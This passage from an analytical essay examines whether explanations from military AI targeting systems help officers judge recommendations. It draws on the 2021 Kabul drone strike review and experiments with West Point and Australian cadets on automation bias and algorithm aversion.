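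Information about a target and an explanation of the model's output are separate needs, and commanders can often manage with only the information. If they have the images and the intercepted calls, they can form their own reasons for thinking a building is a weapons store, whatever weights the model used. If they have only a score, a faithful explanation such as "he changed his phone" would show that the evidence was thin, but it would not add any evidence. Sullivan's argument is strongest on proportionality, because commanders themselves have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. A system should at least show its estimate of civilian harm separately, along with the assumptions behind it.

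Governments have been moving away from the explainability Sullivan wants. NATO's first AI strategy made explainability a core principle, but the revised strategy set no specific goals for it. The 2023 US-led declaration on military AI calls for auditable methods and data but does not mention explainability. He thinks one cause of this shift is the belief that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain.

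Sullivan and Wood disagree mainly about the moment of use. Suppose an officer has watched a detector work on 500 trucks and knows it is reliable in open country. By Wood's standard, she can use it responsibly there. Sullivan would ask why she thought this particular truck was a lawful target, and the detector's general reliability is only part of an answer.

Wood and Sullivan disagree less about review after an attack. Wood says explanations make it much quicker to find out why a system went wrong, which is the work of a learning review. Sullivan expects opaque judgements about proportionality to be only slightly easier to assess after an attack than during it. That is too pessimistic if investigators can replay a stored copy of the system with altered inputs. Requiring systems to be kept in a testable form would therefore address much of Sullivan's concern without showing explanations to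 operators, which Wood thinks is harmful.

### People are opaque too: Kabul, August 2021

Wood points out that humans are opaque too, and often cannot say how they know something. If armies accept that in people, it may seem unfair to demand more of software. The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is a useful test because the military did not use Maven, and people made the judgements that reviewers later examined.

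Three days after an attack at Kabul airport killed 13 Americans, a US strike cell in Qatar followed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, as he drove around the city. Over eight hours, the cell came to believe he was a threat. A Hellfire missile killed him, two other adults and seven children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, had good evidence for his investigation of the Kabul drone strike. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that his team reviewed the same data and intelligence the strike team had, along with the strike team's communications. He also interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He could then compare what people said they had believed with what had been on their screens. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*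 explains that the video showed fleeting evidence of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch.

Said found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes his explanation: "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

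An earlier command investigation shows how this could have happened. Airwars (2023) published excerpts from the 66 partly redacted pages that The New York Times obtained. One official said the decision to strike was based partly on how "carefully" and "gingerly" the driver, Ahmadi, had loaded the car. Ahmadi's ordinary work included collecting water for aid deliveries. Trees and a courtyard overhang limited what the camera could see. After the missile hit, the team took a second, large explosion as a sign that the car had held munitions, but officials later thought a propane or gas tank was a more likely cause.

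These records make confirmation bias a very plausible explanation, but, as with the Vincennes crew, nobody could rerun the events to prove it. Said could have shown the video to 40 other analysts, told half of them to expect a bomber, and compared their judgements. That would have measured how strongly the expectation affects people in general, but it would not have shown whether it affected this team.

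The full report is classified. The Intercept (2021) noted that the public got a one-page summary of the findings and that Said did not share specific intelligence. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticised the findings as too narrow. Said had repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this "very unique" one, which left the programme's basic methods unexamined.

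Airwars found similar mistakes in other declassified cases. In 2015 a strike in Ramadi, Iraq, killed a child whom observers had mistaken for "an unknown heavy object". In 2017 American forces attacked a vehicle because of how fast it was moving, and officials who reviewed the footage quickly saw that the two people killed were children. Airwars chose these excerpts from more than a thousand assessments, so they do not show how common such mistakes are, but they make it hard to treat Kabul as unique. Said recommended changes to procedures, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*.

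Wood is therefore right that no one gets a complete explanation from people. But the reviewers still learned a good deal, because they had the video and messages and could question the people involved. It is reasonable to expect armies to keep equally good records when software makes part of the judgement.

### Do soldiers trust the machine too much?

Much of the legal writing on these systems assumes automation bias, but people may also show algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice more often than its accuracy warrants. Writers have cited the Vincennes disaster as an example of both. Wood quotes a description of the crew as overconfident in Aegis, while Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. Neither account fits the Navy's investigation well. Aegis never identified the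 type of aircraft, but the crew did disregard the correct altitude it gave them.

Experiments can separate the two tendencies better than single disasters can. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

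Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Neither his essay nor the study's abstract gives the size of the difference.

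The comparison shows whether people trusted the analysts or the software more, but not whether they trusted the software too much. Suppose human analysts are right about 90% of their targets and the software is right about 60%. If officers approve 85% of the analysts' targets and 75% of the software's, they prefer the analysts but still approve more of the software's targets than are correct. To detect automation bias in this sense, researchers have to know which recommendations are wrong.

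#### Cadets identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets to judge whether aircraft in drawings or pictures were friendly or hostile from their wing taper, wing tips and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide. In most trials they then received advice that the researchers said came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all 25 or younger with some university education, who had taken the same test in a nine-country survey in 2022.

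The main results come from the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could see all the features they needed.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right advice, as a share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

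The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, and the difference is statistically significant. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain it, but the study's design cannot show this. The cadets had also done much better when practising the task, getting 77% of answers right compared with 52% for the public, though the statistical model's estimates adjust for practice scores.

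The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably misleading as evidence of algorithm aversion. Each cadet did five easier trials, and four of the nine versions of a trial included AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so its total seems to include trials in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet's first answer.

If the AI was right in half of them, it was right in 258, and the paper counts 229 of these as rejections. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets' first answer must have been wrong in almost nine out of ten of the 258. Most of these cadets had probably already given the right answer and kept it.

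The researchers' description of the adviser also mattered. Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers if the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% if it was supposedly still being tested. Whether it was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' greater reliance on supposedly tested advisers as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in an army with honest test results it would be. In the experiment, however, these advisers were wrong as often as those supposedly still being tested. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and a contractor could make the same claim about a poor detector.

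The study could not measure what happens when people miss something because a system did not flag it. Cadets are also younger and less experienced than the officers who approve strikes, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

#### Cadets deciding whether to shoot

Australian researchers tested decisions about force more directly. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked 81 military cadets to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a person appeared with a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone, and could shoot by clicking a mouse. On-screen labels imitating those of an AI system were correct, incorrect or absent.

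The labels had no statistically significant effect. In clear footage, the cadets made the correct decision 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% without labels and 75.9% with incorrect ones. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for labels to matter, so they blurred it for a second group. Those cadets did slightly better with incorrect labels (72.2%) than with correct ones (69.4%), but the difference is probably due to chance. With only 27 cadets in that group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

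The most worrying result involved a person in military clothing holding an unusually shaped camera. The researchers' statistical model estimates that, in clear footage, a cadet had only a 32% chance of correctly holding fire when the label was incorrect and about a 35% chance when it was correct. By these estimates, cadets would usually shoot, and a correct label would do little to prevent the mistake.

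Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets were hesitant to shoot, because decisions to shoot were correct less often than decisions to hold fire (68.9% against 96.1% in clear footage). Those percentages appear to be the share of each type of decision that was correct. If so, nearly a third of the decisions to shoot were mistakes, which fits the camera result and suggests that the cadets hesitated too little.

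In the companion article *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues warn that soldiers may rely on AI too little as well as too much. They suggest that the cadets ignored the labels because the researchers had told them the AI could be wrong, or because people trust their own eyes. Many cadets also said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing the first mistake.

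However, about half of these labels were wrong, so ignoring them was sensible, and the West Point advice was no better. A detector in service might be right 95 times out of 100, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with variable ones. Both experiments may therefore underestimate how often soldiers would accept a reliable system's rare mistakes. The experiments also left out fatigue and the pressure of war.

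### More accurate, or only more willing?

An explanation can make people follow advice more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. In a hypothetical example, a system recommends 100 targets, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 of 100 |
| Persuasive explanation | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
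| Explanation that exposes mistakes | 70 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 87 of 100 |

Both explanations raise approvals and overall accuracy. But the persuasive one doubles the number of wrong targets officers approve, from 8 to 16. An army that measured only overall accuracy would count the persuasive explanation as an improvement.

The published results of *Black Box Warfare* are about approval, so they do not show which of these explanations the experiment resembled. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's advice. That is encouraging, but to confirm it, researchers would need to include wrong recommendations and count how many of them people caught. The West Point and Australian studies included wrong advice but did not test explanations.

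The closest evidence on accuracy comes from the mine-hunting test described earlier, in which heat maps did not improve sonar operators' classifications. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow, particularly among people who know little about AI. Designs that make users check the advice for themselves work better. There is some evidence that explanations make military personnel more willing to follow a system, but these experiments have so far produced no evidence that explanations make them more accurate.

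Shereshevsky worries that software can produce so many lawful targets that limited capacity no longer restrains armies. If officers' reluctance to trust software has been preventing some strikes on those targets, explanations that remove the reluctance would increase the destruction, even if every target is lawful.

An explanation on the operator's screen does not prove that relying on the system was reasonable. But an operator who had no chance to check the explanation might reasonably have believed it, even if it did not accurately reflect how the system reached its output. In that case, the reviewer should ask who approved the display and whether anyone had tested it with wrong alerts.

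The experiments do not justify assuming that the operator either approved recommendations without checking them or distrusted them. A 95% approval rate may be appropriate if 95% of the recommendations were right, so the rate alone does not show a failure to check. Armies could measure how often officers catch errors by planting known mistakes in training exercises. If officers from the same unit had caught 45 of 50 planted mistakes, a reviewer would want to know why the mistake under review got through. If they had caught five, the command knew, or could have known, that its human check was not working.

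Asking operators whether the system influenced them is less reliable. Cadets who viewed the blurred Australian footage said incorrect labels had harmed their decisions 45.2% of the time, yet the labels had no measurable effect on the results. Operators may also deny an influence that was real.

Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army instructs staff in its procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error lies with the organisation and not with a bias in the operator. Before concluding that an officer who spent 20 seconds on a target trusted the machine too much, a reviewer should therefore look at what his superiors had told him to check.
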